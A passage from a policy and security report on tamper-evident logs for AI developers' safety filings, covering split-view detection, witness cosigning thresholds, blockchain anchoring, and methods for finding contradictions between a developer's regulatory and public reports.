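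Eventual detection doesn't deter someone who only needs a lie to work briefly. Oxford and colleagues describe a "smash-and-grab" attacker who steals information and doesn't care who finds out later. Tarnfield might accept discovery in June if a false framework gets Heron past a regulator in March. The parties should therefore run an extra comparison before any decision that depends on a logged document.

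### When the suspect carries the messages

Gossip fails if the operator can change checkpoints in transit between monitors. The operator could replace R\* with R in the researcher's email, and the AI Office would see a match.

The researcher can digitally sign the message, but this only helps if the AI Office has the researcher's real public key. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) studies this problem for messaging services, where the server under suspicion delivers all the messages. When Alice gets a new phone and loses her old key, the server has to tell her contacts about her new key. It can give them a fake key, sign messages in her name and show her a different log from everyone else. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that users can't prevent this if they communicate only through the server. They need to communicate outside it at least once each time someone replaces a key.

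In an October 2026 design, a user, Alice, meets one existing contact after a reset, for example to scan a QR code, and gets the recent history from that person. Her other contacts accept her new key only after a majority of her contacts have confirmed it. In each round, every user signs the server's current hash of the key directory and sends it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Missing messages or bad signatures lead to further checks outside the server.

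Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all users end up with the same data or someone obtains evidence of misconduct that anyone can verify. They also prove that users can't fabricate such evidence against an honest server. The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that everyone is always online, the network of contacts never changes, and an attacker has compromised at most one user in each neighbourhood. Kucherenko and colleagues say that the protocol is not ready for use.

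Regulators don't need anything this elaborate, because they can exchange keys at a meeting and meet again whenever a key changes. They can also read the 64 characters aloud to someone whose voice they know. But they need to notice when a suspect is carrying their messages. This could happen if Tarnfield hosts the online data room where officials read its reports, if an auditor at its offices can only use Tarnfield's computers, or if an official asks Tarnfield's own AI model whether two checkpoints match.

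### A fixed schedule for checkpoints

A checkpoint shows only how many entries the log has and when the operator signed it. It doesn't reveal the documents' contents, as long as the developer used salts where someone could guess the text. If anyone can already read the entries, the checkpoint reveals almost nothing new.

A checkpoint reveals the log's size, which matters more when the records are confidential, such as incident reports or the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to the states. If the size goes from 8 to 9 on a Tuesday, everyone who gets the checkpoint knows that someone filed something that day. An investor might guess that Tarnfield has had an accident.

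The operator can hide the timing by signing one checkpoint at noon every Monday, whether or not there are new entries. The number of entries that week remains visible, but in a log shared by ten developers, it usually won't identify the company. The operator could also add dummy entries to bring every week to the same total, but regulators would then need a way to confirm that a dummy isn't a hidden document.

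A fixed schedule also lets all monitors compare the same checkpoint, such as Monday's, so the sizes should be equal and any conflict is immediate proof of a split view. *VCT* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of conversations with language models, achieves something similar by pausing all conversations while a user's devices compare root hashes. The schedule also protects whistleblowers. An operator who can sign at any time could give each reader a checkpoint with a slightly different timestamp, then trace a leaked copy to one person. If only one checkpoint per week is valid, a second one is suspicious.

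The disadvantage is that a regulator may have to wait a week for an inclusion proof. Daily checkpoints are probably a better compromise for frameworks and model reports, with weekly ones for incident records. The monitors could still compare them once a week.

None of the laws on sharing documents mentions checkpoints. California may not have the authority to send its summaries of internal-use risk to New York, but New York couldn't read them from a root hash. The restrictions on sharing documents therefore seem unlikely to cover root hashes, though each office should ask its lawyers before the first exchange.

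Having few parties also makes it easier for the operator to target one, because it knows who its readers are and can recognise the AI Office's computers. Regulators can make some of their log downloads through an anonymous connection, an idea borrowed from Dahlberg and colleagues. The operator then doesn't know who is asking and may send the branch meant for another reader.

The AI Office should also compare the checkpoint that came with Tarnfield's filing, or verify that a fresh one from the public log extends it before using the fresh one instead. If Tarnfield attached a checkpoint from the false branch, a fresh one will still match everyone else's, so comparing it alone won't reveal the split.

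### What a mismatch proves

Two conflicting signatures prove that someone used the operator's key to sign two different logs. They don't show who did it or why, and most known cases were accidents.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, a log signed inconsistent checkpoints. One happened because Izenpe reused a key for its test log. Another followed a botched database recovery in 2017, and two happened in 2020 when an operator connected a test log to a production log's storage. Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to a deliberate split view.

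Given this record, an accident is the best first guess, but the record can't show that deliberate forks are rare. Ayer could only count failures that somebody noticed, so his list would miss a fork shown only to one browser that never compares checkpoints. Tarnfield may also have a stronger motive to deceive a regulator than a certificate log's operator has to deceive anyone.

The monitors can learn more by finding the first entry that differs between their copies:

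| What the monitors find | What it shows | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different roots for the same size, both validly signed | The operator's key signed two logs | A shared test key, a failed recovery or a stolen key |
| Different sizes and no valid consistency proof | Nothing certain yet | An outage or a software bug |
| Entries that don't produce the signed root | The log is damaged or someone altered it | A hardware fault |
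| Two texts of framework 2.1, both signed by Tarnfield | Tarnfield's key signed two texts under one version number | A draft filed by mistake or a stolen key |

The last row is the most serious for Tarnfield because it signed both entries, while the checkpoints are evidence only against the operator. If the first difference is an entry marked as a test, the cause is probably a configuration error.

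Hardware faults can leave a recognisable trace. Ayer's monitor was one of those that detected the damage to the Yeti 2022 log, because the 65,569,149 entries it had downloaded didn't produce the signed root. Ayer writes on agwa.name that he narrowed the problem down to one entry and tried flipping each bit of its hash. One flip gave a hash that fitted the tree, which supported the operator's explanation that a single bit had changed. By contrast, a threshold that changes from 50% to 20% in an otherwise intact framework doesn't look like a random fault.

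A stolen key is harder to rule out. A thief can use it to sign a false but technically valid checkpoint, either to deceive a regulator or to frame the operator. A dishonest operator can also claim theft after getting caught, so the claim is more credible if the operator reported the theft before anyone found the conflict. If Tarnfield's documents are in two independent logs and both have the same fork, the claim is much weaker, because a thief would have needed both keys.

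Better software can prevent some of the accidents. Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs, detects reused keys and stops two copies of a log from writing at the same time. Ayer recommends that every log use a similar safeguard. A regulator could require one of any operator, which would make it harder for a dishonest operator to pass off a split view as an accident.

When monitors find that an operator has signed conflicting checkpoints, they should send both to all the other parties before contacting the operator. This prevents a dishonest operator from hiding the conflict by persuading the first monitor to keep quiet, and an honest one can still explain what happened. The parties should then stop accepting new entries from that log, even if the cause looks innocent, and ask developers to use another one.

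The old log still has value as evidence. After someone compromised a certificate log's key in 2020, browsers retired the log but continued to count its earlier promises for some purposes. Regulators would be in a better position if they had saved their checkpoints, because a thief can't alter those copies. If all ten parties hold the same checkpoint from before the theft, they can still rely on every entry it covers.

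## Require witnesses to sign each checkpoint

Monitors who compare checkpoints may not find a split view until a regulator has already acted on the false log. Witnesses can stop a split view earlier. A witness is an outside party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last checkpoint the witness signed. If the AI Office rejects every checkpoint without enough witness signatures, it also rejects any document that exists only in the false log.

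### What a witness does

Suppose a witness last signed the log of Tarnfield, the invented developer, when it had four entries. The operator now wants a signature for eight. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification that several public witnesses follow, this takes five steps:

1. The operator sends the new checkpoint, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
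2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated size with its own records.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the size hasn't changed, it checks that the root hash hasn't either.
4. It saves the new checkpoint.
5. It signs the checkpoint together with the current time and returns the signature.

The operator collects signatures from several witnesses and attaches them to the checkpoint. A reader counts the valid signatures from witnesses on an agreed list and rejects the checkpoint if there are too few.

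Suppose the witness has signed R\*, the root of the public log, where framework 2.1 has a 50% threshold. The operator then asks it to sign R, the root of the false log, where the threshold is 20%. Both logs have eight entries, so the witness sees two different roots for the same size and refuses to sign. Waiting until the false log has nine entries doesn't help, because no valid consistency proof connects R\* to the longer log's root. The attempt also leaves evidence, since the witness now has both roots signed by the operator.

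The witness has to save the checkpoint before signing it. Otherwise a crash between the two steps could leave it with no record of what it had signed. It also has to finish checking and saving one checkpoint before it checks another. Otherwise the operator could submit both branches at once, both would pass the check against the four-entry log, and the witness would sign both.

A witness with no records of a log accepts the first checkpoint it receives. A new witness, or an old one that has just restored a backup, could therefore sign the false branch. Witnesses should start before the first document goes into the log, and one that loses its records should get the latest checkpoint from the other witnesses before it signs again.

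The witnesses' signatures come with the checkpoint, so readers can check them offline with the witnesses' public keys and don't have to contact the witnesses. This works even if Tarnfield controls the network that delivered the file, as long as readers get the list of keys from someone other than Tarnfield.

### How many signatures to require

Let *n* be the number of witnesses, *f* the number that are dishonest, hacked or faulty, and *t* the number of signatures that readers require. To show two conflicting checkpoints, the operator needs *t* signatures on each, or 2*t* in total. An honest witness signs at most one of them, but a dishonest one may sign both. The operator can therefore collect at most:

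(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*

If 2*t* is greater than *n* + *f*, at least one of the checkpoints will have too few signatures.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. The log can keep working without them only if *t* is at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*, so fewer than a third of the witnesses can be dishonest.

With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, 2*t* has to exceed 9, so *t* must be at least 5. It can't be more than 5, because only five witnesses are honest. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. At most two of those can be dishonest, so at least one honest witness would have had to sign both checkpoints.

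This protection fails at *t* = 4. If witnesses W1 to W5 are honest and W6 and W7 are dishonest, the operator can send R to W1 and W2, send R\* to W3, W4 and W5, and have W6 and W7 sign both. R then has four signatures and R\* has five, so the AI Office accepts one log and the public accepts the other, although no honest witness broke a rule.

The table shows the choices for seven witnesses.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that stop the log |
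|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

If the operator tries the same trick when readers require five, R gets only four signatures. The attempt can also make the log unusable. W1 and W2 will never sign anything that extends R\*, so if W6 and W7 later stop cooperating, only three witnesses can sign the public log.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same threshold and add a condition on how often witnesses are online. If two of seven witnesses are dishonest, the other five must always be online. With nine witnesses, two of them still dishonest, and a threshold of six, one honest witness could be offline. Downtime matters less for safety documents than for web pages, since an operator who can't get a fifth signature can try again a few hours later.

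A low signature threshold for users can still be safe if monitors apply a higher one. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's guide to adding a log to a small web service, gives an example in which users accept signatures from three out of ten witness operators and monitors require at least eight. Any group of three and any group of eight share at least one member, so if all the witnesses are honest, users and monitors must have the same log. To allow for one dishonest witness, monitors would need nine signatures.

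Witnesses don't force an operator to show everyone its latest checkpoint. Tarnfield's operator could log a weak framework as entry 9, give the AI Office a valid proof, and keep showing monitors the eight-entry log. The log hasn't forked, but the monitors don't see the weak framework. The witness specification lists this as an open problem. Valsorda suggests that monitors check the time in the witnesses' signatures, a check that took about 15 lines of code. If the operator has to publish a checkpoint every week, a monitor should reject one with signatures from last month.

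### From thousands of witnesses to a handful

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, wanted thousands of witnesses for services such as certificate authorities and software updates. Collecting a separate signature from each became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Their protocol, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures into one, typically under 100 bytes. CoSi also records which witnesses were missing, so readers can check the signature against the keys of the rest.

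In tests with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a certificate log server took a 315-line code change. With more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 of them could conspire without being able to create a fork, in line with the one-third limit above.

CoSi assumes that the witnesses are reliable and run by independent people or organisations. It also lets the authority choose the witnesses and publish the list. For safety documents, that would allow a dishonest log operator to fill the list with friendly witnesses, so the regulators should publish it instead.

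Meiklejohn and colleagues designed their protocol for fewer witnesses and dropped the tree. Each witness signs separately, without communicating with the others. A checkpoint is 112 bytes and each witness signature is 64 bytes, so five signatures add only 320 bytes.

The team simulated the protocol on one workstation, with a delay of 100 milliseconds on every message. In settings modelled on messaging services and certificate logs, enough witnesses accepted a new checkpoint within half a second. Acceptance took 3.1 seconds in the harshest setting, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the others could be offline 10% of the time. A reader then needed about 0.2 seconds to collect the signatures.

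The security proof requires all readers to use the same witnesses, and the paper leaves changes to the list for future research. Changing the list can let the operator get two conflicting branches signed even if every witness is honest. Suppose the regulators replace three of the seven witnesses, but the AI Office still uses the old list while New York uses the new one. Four witnesses are on both lists. The operator can get two of them and the three that were replaced to sign one branch, and the other two and the three replacements to sign another, so each branch has five signatures.

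To avoid this, the regulators could ask both the old and new witnesses to sign one last checkpoint, and then accept only the new witnesses' signatures on later ones. They also need to keep the old witness lists to check old filings. A good model is Sigsum, a free system for logging signed checksums, which never changes a published list of logs and witnesses and gives each new list its own name (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*).

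### Witness networks in 2026

Public witnesses already follow several software logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an early network covered the following:

- Go's checksum database, which records the hash of each version of software packages for the Go programming language
- the logs of Sigsum and Sigstore
- logs of Android software and of firmware for Linux computers

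None of these logs is for AI safety documents, but a witness doesn't need to understand what a log contains. The Witness Network, which collects public witnesses, keeps an open list of logs, and participating witnesses automatically add new logs from it. Valsorda got the keyserver's log onto the testing list by submitting a few lines of text. A log for safety documents could start the same way.

Most of these witnesses are not ready for important filings:

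- In April, Google had witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before full use, but was still preparing its production witness.
- IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. Its production witness is still under construction and has no launch date.
- The company Geomys also runs a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users are fairly likely to run into bugs and that an outage won't alert anyone by phone.

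Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis run Sigsum's production witnesses, but Rudberg points out that all three companies have the same parent. transparency.dev describes a similar weakness in ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices. Custodians around the world look after the devices, but one Google team is behind the whole network. Someone who controlled the parent company or that team might be able to corrupt every witness.

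Valsorda's keyserver has more independent witnesses, run by Google, Mullvad and Geomys. Readers require signatures from two of the three, and getting them adds less than a second. However, Geomys also operates the log. If it were dishonest, it could get Google's signature on one branch and Mullvad's on the other, then add its own to both. Valsorda presents the keyserver as a demonstration, but anyone who copies this design should not count the log operator's signature toward the required two.

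Web browsers may come to rely on witnesses too. In the IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), each certificate includes signatures from outside parties that check the certificate authority's log. These signatures guard against an authority signing two conflicting versions of its log. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications from July for test versions of these signers. Sigstore also plans to build witnessing into its new log.

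### Choose witnesses that one party can't control

A witness needs little storage or computing power, because it only stores the latest checkpoint of each log and checks short proofs. The regulators can therefore choose witnesses mainly for their independence.

| Witness | Reason to refuse a fork | Dependence to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | They rely on the filings | Orders from the same government |
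| Government test institutes | They test the same models | Access agreements with the developer |
| Auditors | They need to know which text they audited | Fees from the developer |
| Universities | They gain nothing from a false filing | Research grants and donated computing power |
| Rival labs | They benefit if a competitor gets caught | Shared investors and cloud contracts |
| News organisations | A fork would make a good story | Licensing deals with AI companies |

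Rival labs could serve as witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest something similar for certificate logs, whose operators could act as witnesses for each other. A rival could refuse to sign in order to delay Tarnfield's filing, but one refusal has no effect if only five of the seven witnesses must sign. The greater risk is that two labs agree to overlook each other's forks.

The number *f* should be the size of the largest group of witnesses that one party could corrupt or compel. Suppose the seven witnesses include a university, an auditor and a newspaper in the United States. A secret court order could compel all three and forbid them to talk about it. Then *f* is 3, so 2*t* and *n* + *f* are both 10, and a threshold of five no longer prevents a split view. With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, no more than two should share an owner, a main source of income or a government.

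The following list passes the test for governments:

- EU: the AI Office and a German newspaper
- United States: New York's office and a rival lab
- United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and a university
- Canada: an audit firm

All three witnesses could still depend financially on Tarnfield, the company under suspicion, if it pays the auditor, funds the university's research and licenses the newspaper's archive. The regulators should therefore ask each witness every year to declare its contracts with developers and with the log's operator.

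Shared software creates another kind of dependence. If five witnesses run the same program, one bug could make all of them sign both branches. The readers' software can fail as well. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, a notice from Croatia's computer security centre, describes a counting flaw, since fixed, in a Sigstore library that let a single compromised log meet a requirement for several logs. A regulator's software should count different organisations rather than signatures, and whoever tests it should try submitting five signatures from one witness.

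Each reader can also add its own conditions. For example, the AI Office could require its own witness to be one of the five. To deceive the office, an operator would then have to get that witness to sign the false branch, and the office could detect the fork by comparing its witness's records with anyone else's.

### Anchor the root in a blockchain or a newspaper

Another way to prevent split views is to publish the root hash where everyone sees the same thing. *Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017) uses Bitcoin's blockchain, a public list of transactions that many computers copy and check. The operator puts the root hash into a transaction from a known address. Each document comes with two proofs, one that its hash is under that root and one that the transaction is in the blockchain. The operator would have to show the AI Office a different blockchain to give it a different root that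 others can't see.

One transaction can cover any number of documents. It cost about $4.21 in December 2017, so daily anchoring at that price would have cost around $1,540 a year. The price is unpredictable, and the same transaction cost $0.28 at the start of that year.

Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to gain enough computing power to fork the whole blockchain. An eclipse attack is much cheaper. The attacker controls the victim's internet connection, hides the real blocks of new transactions and supplies false ones. If the victim waits for six blocks before trusting a transaction, an attack lasting a week would have cost about $8.3 million. The victim would receive a block only every 1.4 days, instead of about every ten minutes. If the victim became suspicious after three hours without a block, the cost would have risen to about $92 million.

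These prices are nine years old, but the defence still works. The AI Office can also compare the latest block with one fetched by a mobile phone on a different network.

The blockchain doesn't check that each root extends the last. Tarnfield's operator could publish R in one transaction and R\* in another, then point each audience to a different one. Both would be public, but someone would have to collect every transaction from the operator's address and check that the roots form one history. The blockchain also stores only the hash, so the operator could anchor a document and never release it. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn propose separate archives to store the files.

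A printed newspaper can do the same job. The timestamping company Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995. The operator pays for a small advertisement containing the week's root hash, and libraries keep copies that nobody can quietly replace. An eclipse attack would require giving the victim a fake newspaper. But this method is slow, and someone has to type in or scan 64 characters to check the hash. All readers also have to agree on one newspaper, or the operator could print R in one and R\* in another.

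Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn prefer a blockchain partly because someone must assemble a group of witnesses without fake members. That is a serious problem for an open software project, but less so for regulators, who can choose institutions they already know. Witnesses can also refuse to sign a fork before anyone relies on it. They are therefore the better main defence, with a weekly anchor as a cheap backup in case more witnesses are dishonest than the threshold allows.

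### Witnesses don't read the documents

A witness sees a few hashes and verifies that the log's history hasn't changed. transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Tarnfield's witnesses would sign a checkpoint even if the log contained a false model report, left out a serious incident, or included two different texts of framework 2.1.

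Witnesses could catch the duplicate if they also compared the entries. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses check that each software version number has only one program. With a thousand safety documents, a witness could similarly download the entries and refuse to sign if two texts have the same number. Regulators have to look at the entries anyway, so they could do this check while universities and newspapers do only the simple one. If readers require signatures from five of seven witnesses, three refusals would block the duplicate.

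A developer might also announce that seven respected institutions had signed its safety report. The agreement with each witness should forbid this, and the published list of witnesses should state that a signature is not an endorsement of any document in the log.

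## Compare what different documents claim

Tarnfield, the invented developer, can mislead people without forking a log. It can file a model report with the AI Office, publish a transparency report that gives a different impression, and log both. The two documents have different titles and separate slots, so every hash, proof and witness signature is valid. Only someone who reads both reports can find the difference.

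Turning two long reports into lists of claims and comparing the lists works better than reading the reports one after the other. Otherwise, the reader has to remember a figure from page 12 of one report when it comes up on page 140 of the other.

### List the claims and match them

For each claim, the checker should record:

- the exact words, the page number and the hash of the document
- the model snapshot
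- the test, including the number of tasks and the tools the model could use
- the result
- the date of the test
- the threshold that applies, and whether the model reached it

Some claims will be missing details. For example, "Heron performed within expected limits" has no snapshot, test or date. The checker should leave those fields blank instead of guessing, because the blanks show what to ask the developer.

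Two people should list the claims separately, which also lets them estimate roughly how many they both missed. Suppose the first person finds 120 claims, the second finds 100, and 80 are on both lists. The second person then found two thirds of the first person's claims. If they also found two thirds of all the claims, there are 150 in total. The two lists contain 140 different claims, so about ten are missing. The real number is probably higher, because a claim that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to spot too.

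The checker then pairs claims about the same subject. Developers revise their tests, so the checker can't match claims by a test's name alone. It can also compare the number of tasks, since a test with 50 tasks and one with 42 are probably different versions.

For each pair that differs, the checker asks whether both claims could be true. As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, a tool for finding conflicts between workplace rules, use a strict definition. Two rules contradict each other only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. Similarly, two claims about a test contradict each other only if they concern the same snapshot, test and conditions and can't both be true. This gives four types of mismatch:

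- Version change: the claims are about different snapshots of the model or different versions of the test.
- Narrower scope: one claim covers only part of what the other covers.
- Looser wording: one claim is a vaguer statement that is compatible with the other.
- Contradiction: the claims can't both be true.

Claims that appear in only one document go on a separate list. Many of these differences will be lawful, because the public is entitled only to a summary. The checker should still look for a pattern in the missing claims, such as all of them being bad results.

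### Two reports on Heron

In this example, Tarnfield tested a snapshot called H1 in October 2026 and a later one, H2, in November, then released H2 in December. Both reports give 20% as the threshold for the pathogen test.

| Subject | Model report for the AI Office | Public transparency report | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen test | H2 completed 31% on 24 November and reached the threshold | H1 completed 14% on 13 October and did not reach the threshold | Version change |
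| Dangerous requests | H2 refused 98% in English and 71% in eleven other languages | H2 refused 98% in English | Narrower scope |
| Attacks on a test network | H2 took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts | H2 "showed some ability" to attack networks | Looser wording |
| Outside testing | Outside testers had H2 for four days | Outside testers had the released model for six weeks | Contradiction |

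The last row is a contradiction only because H2 is the released model. If neither report identified the released snapshot, the checker would have to ask Tarnfield before drawing a conclusion. The contradiction could still have an innocent explanation. The testers may have had H1 for most of the six weeks, and whoever wrote the public report may not have known that the snapshot changed.

The first row is only a version change, but it is the most misleading. Both figures are correct, yet the public is told that Heron is below the threshold when the model on sale is above it. The four types describe how two claims relate, not how much harm the difference does, so a checker should flag every pair of claims whose threshold status differs, whatever its type. The state laws on false statements also cover misleading ones, so Tarnfield couldn't defend itself just by showing that H1 scored 14%.

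The checker should send Tarnfield the list of mismatches with a question about each. Tarnfield's answers should go into the log too, so that it can't give regulators in New York and Brussels different explanations.

### How well language models find contradictions

The number of possible pairs grows quickly. As Sami's team worked with a local government's staff policies, which contain 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. Their tool narrows these down in two stages:

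1. A language model adds a sentence of context to each clause, such as whom the rule applies to. The software then looks for clauses on similar subjects. It also gets the model to invent a rule that would contradict each clause, and favours real clauses that resemble the invented one. A small model screens the resulting pairs and keeps any that might conflict.
2. A second model judges each remaining pair, with five clauses of surrounding text on either side of both.

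To test the tool, the team planted 100 contradictions in the policies. With the surrounding text included, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that is now about a year old, found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Without that text, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the next clause, which was left out, contained an exception.

The models did worse on contradictions between two documents, which matter most here. They found 82–94% of the contradictions within a single policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. In a university's regulations, they found 74–83% of the contradictions between documents. If Tarnfield's reports contained 20 contradictions and the tool found 55–59% of them, it would miss eight or nine. Finding no contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two documents agree.

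An earlier test, *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), got the opposite result. Its models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, found conflicts between two documents more easily than conflicts within one. The harder search in the newer test doesn't fully explain the difference. Of the 24 planted contradictions that GPT-5.1 missed, it considered and rejected 16, usually because it classified the two clauses as applying to different situations.

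This mistake could easily happen with safety documents. If Tarnfield is vague about which snapshot it tested, the model comparing the claims can wrongly classify almost any conflict as a version change. A checker should give the model the completed fields for both claims, and mark the pair as unresolved if either one is missing the snapshot.

Pasting whole documents into a model and asking for contradictions works badly. When As Sami and colleagues tried this with two other models, looking only for contradictions within single policies, the models found over 90% of them but raised seven to eight false alarms for each real contradiction.

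The tool also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. For example, two of the university's policies required staff to report discrimination on different forms. In 750 pages of US Defense Department personnel rules, the tool flagged 30 possible contradictions. Four language models voted on each one, people checked the shortlist by hand, and two were real. Human review seems necessary at this stage. *LegalWiz* (2025), a similar multi-stage system for legal documents, also uses human annotators to make its results more reliable.

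Most of this evidence comes from artificial conflicts. Sami's team cites a review of 46 studies in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. The team's own documents contain rules rather than test results, and nobody wrote them to deceive. A developer that wants to hide a contradiction can choose its wording with a checker in mind and run the same software on its drafts.

Newer models will probably do better, but a regulator shouldn't rely on a model from the developer it is checking. It could use models from several developers and read every pair that any of them flags. Confidential reports may also have to stay on the regulator's computers. Phi-4, a much smaller model with freely available weights, found 65 of the 100 planted contradictions with 9 false alarms. The first stage of that test used an OpenAI model in the cloud, so the regulator would also need a local replacement for that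 model.

### What drug regulators' files revealed

Researchers have already used this kind of comparison to show that a regulator and the public got different pictures of the same products. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the failures. The FDA then publishes its own reviews of the evidence. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues took the reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

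| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journal articles on 12 antidepressants covered 51 trials, 94% of which appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of all trials of these drugs were positive. The drugs' overall effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, reports that the published effect was larger for every drug.

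Some articles presented failed trials as successes by leaving out unfavourable results or by replacing the trial's main measure with a secondary one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* counts ten such cases among 105 trials and notes that nobody could have identified them without the FDA's reviews. An AI developer could do the same by waiting until the tests are over to choose which one to present as the main measure of danger.

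Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They matched trials to articles by design, length, drugs and number of patients in each group, and had the data extracted twice. They treated the first result in an article's results section as its main one. A fixed rule like this stops a checker from picking whichever sentence looks worst for the company.

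For the newer drugs, articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2008 counts imply 3 out of 36, or 8%, so the later paper may have classified one trial differently.) The exaggeration of the drugs' effect also fell by half. Between the two groups of drugs, journals and US lawmakers introduced rules on registering trials and reporting their results. These rules may have caused the improvement, but the comparison can't prove that they did, and it covers only 30 newer trials.

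The counts don't show who was responsible for the gap. Companies may not have submitted failed trials for publication, or journals may have rejected them. The regulator's files can be incomplete too. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested FDA data on six drugs, but the release lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

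Outsiders can't currently make Turner's comparison for AI, because the regulators' files are confidential. The regulators could make it themselves, or let researchers read old filings after a few years, when most of the details would be less dangerous to reveal.

### What outside readers have caught at AI labs

Outsiders have compared successive versions of a company's public documents and found changes that the company didn't point out. In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities in both its base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow task, which could bring out abilities that the ordinary model doesn't show.

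The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such general promise. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, and it still calls for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. In the terms used above, this is a narrower scope.

An appendix to the new framework lists 12 changes, and none mentions the narrower promise. The closest is "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities. OpenAI called these "key changes", so it didn't claim that the list was complete. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

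Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also reports that he was glad the company had updated the framework and pointed out that it didn't strictly have to. A checker should compare the full texts before reading the company's list of changes, because someone who starts with the list may overlook changes it omits.

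Another reported change shows why a checker needs to look up definitions. Goldman and Kahn write that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable safeguards. In the 2023 version, "medium" is the level of risk that remains after safeguards, while "High" in the 2025 version describes what a model can do before them. The same model could therefore be "medium" under the 2023 version and "High" under the 2025 one, so part of the apparent weakening comes from the change in terms.

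The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Public radio stations reported the findings in July 2026, including WBUR in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

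Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, and that several reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, which got a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose model weights are public.

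The grades are a matter of judgement, but anyone with the old and new frameworks can check whether a pledge has changed. The index's key findings don't quote the two wordings side by side, so a reader has to look them up. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a condition about competitors that lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The 12-item list mentions this condition, so OpenAI didn't hide it.

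Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, so there may soon be a new version to compare. Saving the current version now would keep it available for that comparison.

### Two versions over time or at the same time

OpenAI and the other labs changed their frameworks over time, but on any given day everyone could read the same version. These changes therefore aren't split views, though they can matter a great deal. A log would record each version as an ordinary entry.

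To prove a split view, a checker needs copies that two audiences received as the current version at the same time. When two copies differ, the checker should first find out whether one replaced the other, as with Anthropic's two risk reports that had the same date on the cover. The simplest way to do this is to get both copies again on the same day and record the time and source of each.

I know of no documented case in which an AI lab gave two audiences different versions of the same safety document at the same time. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because most filings with regulators are confidential and the public can't compare them with other documents.

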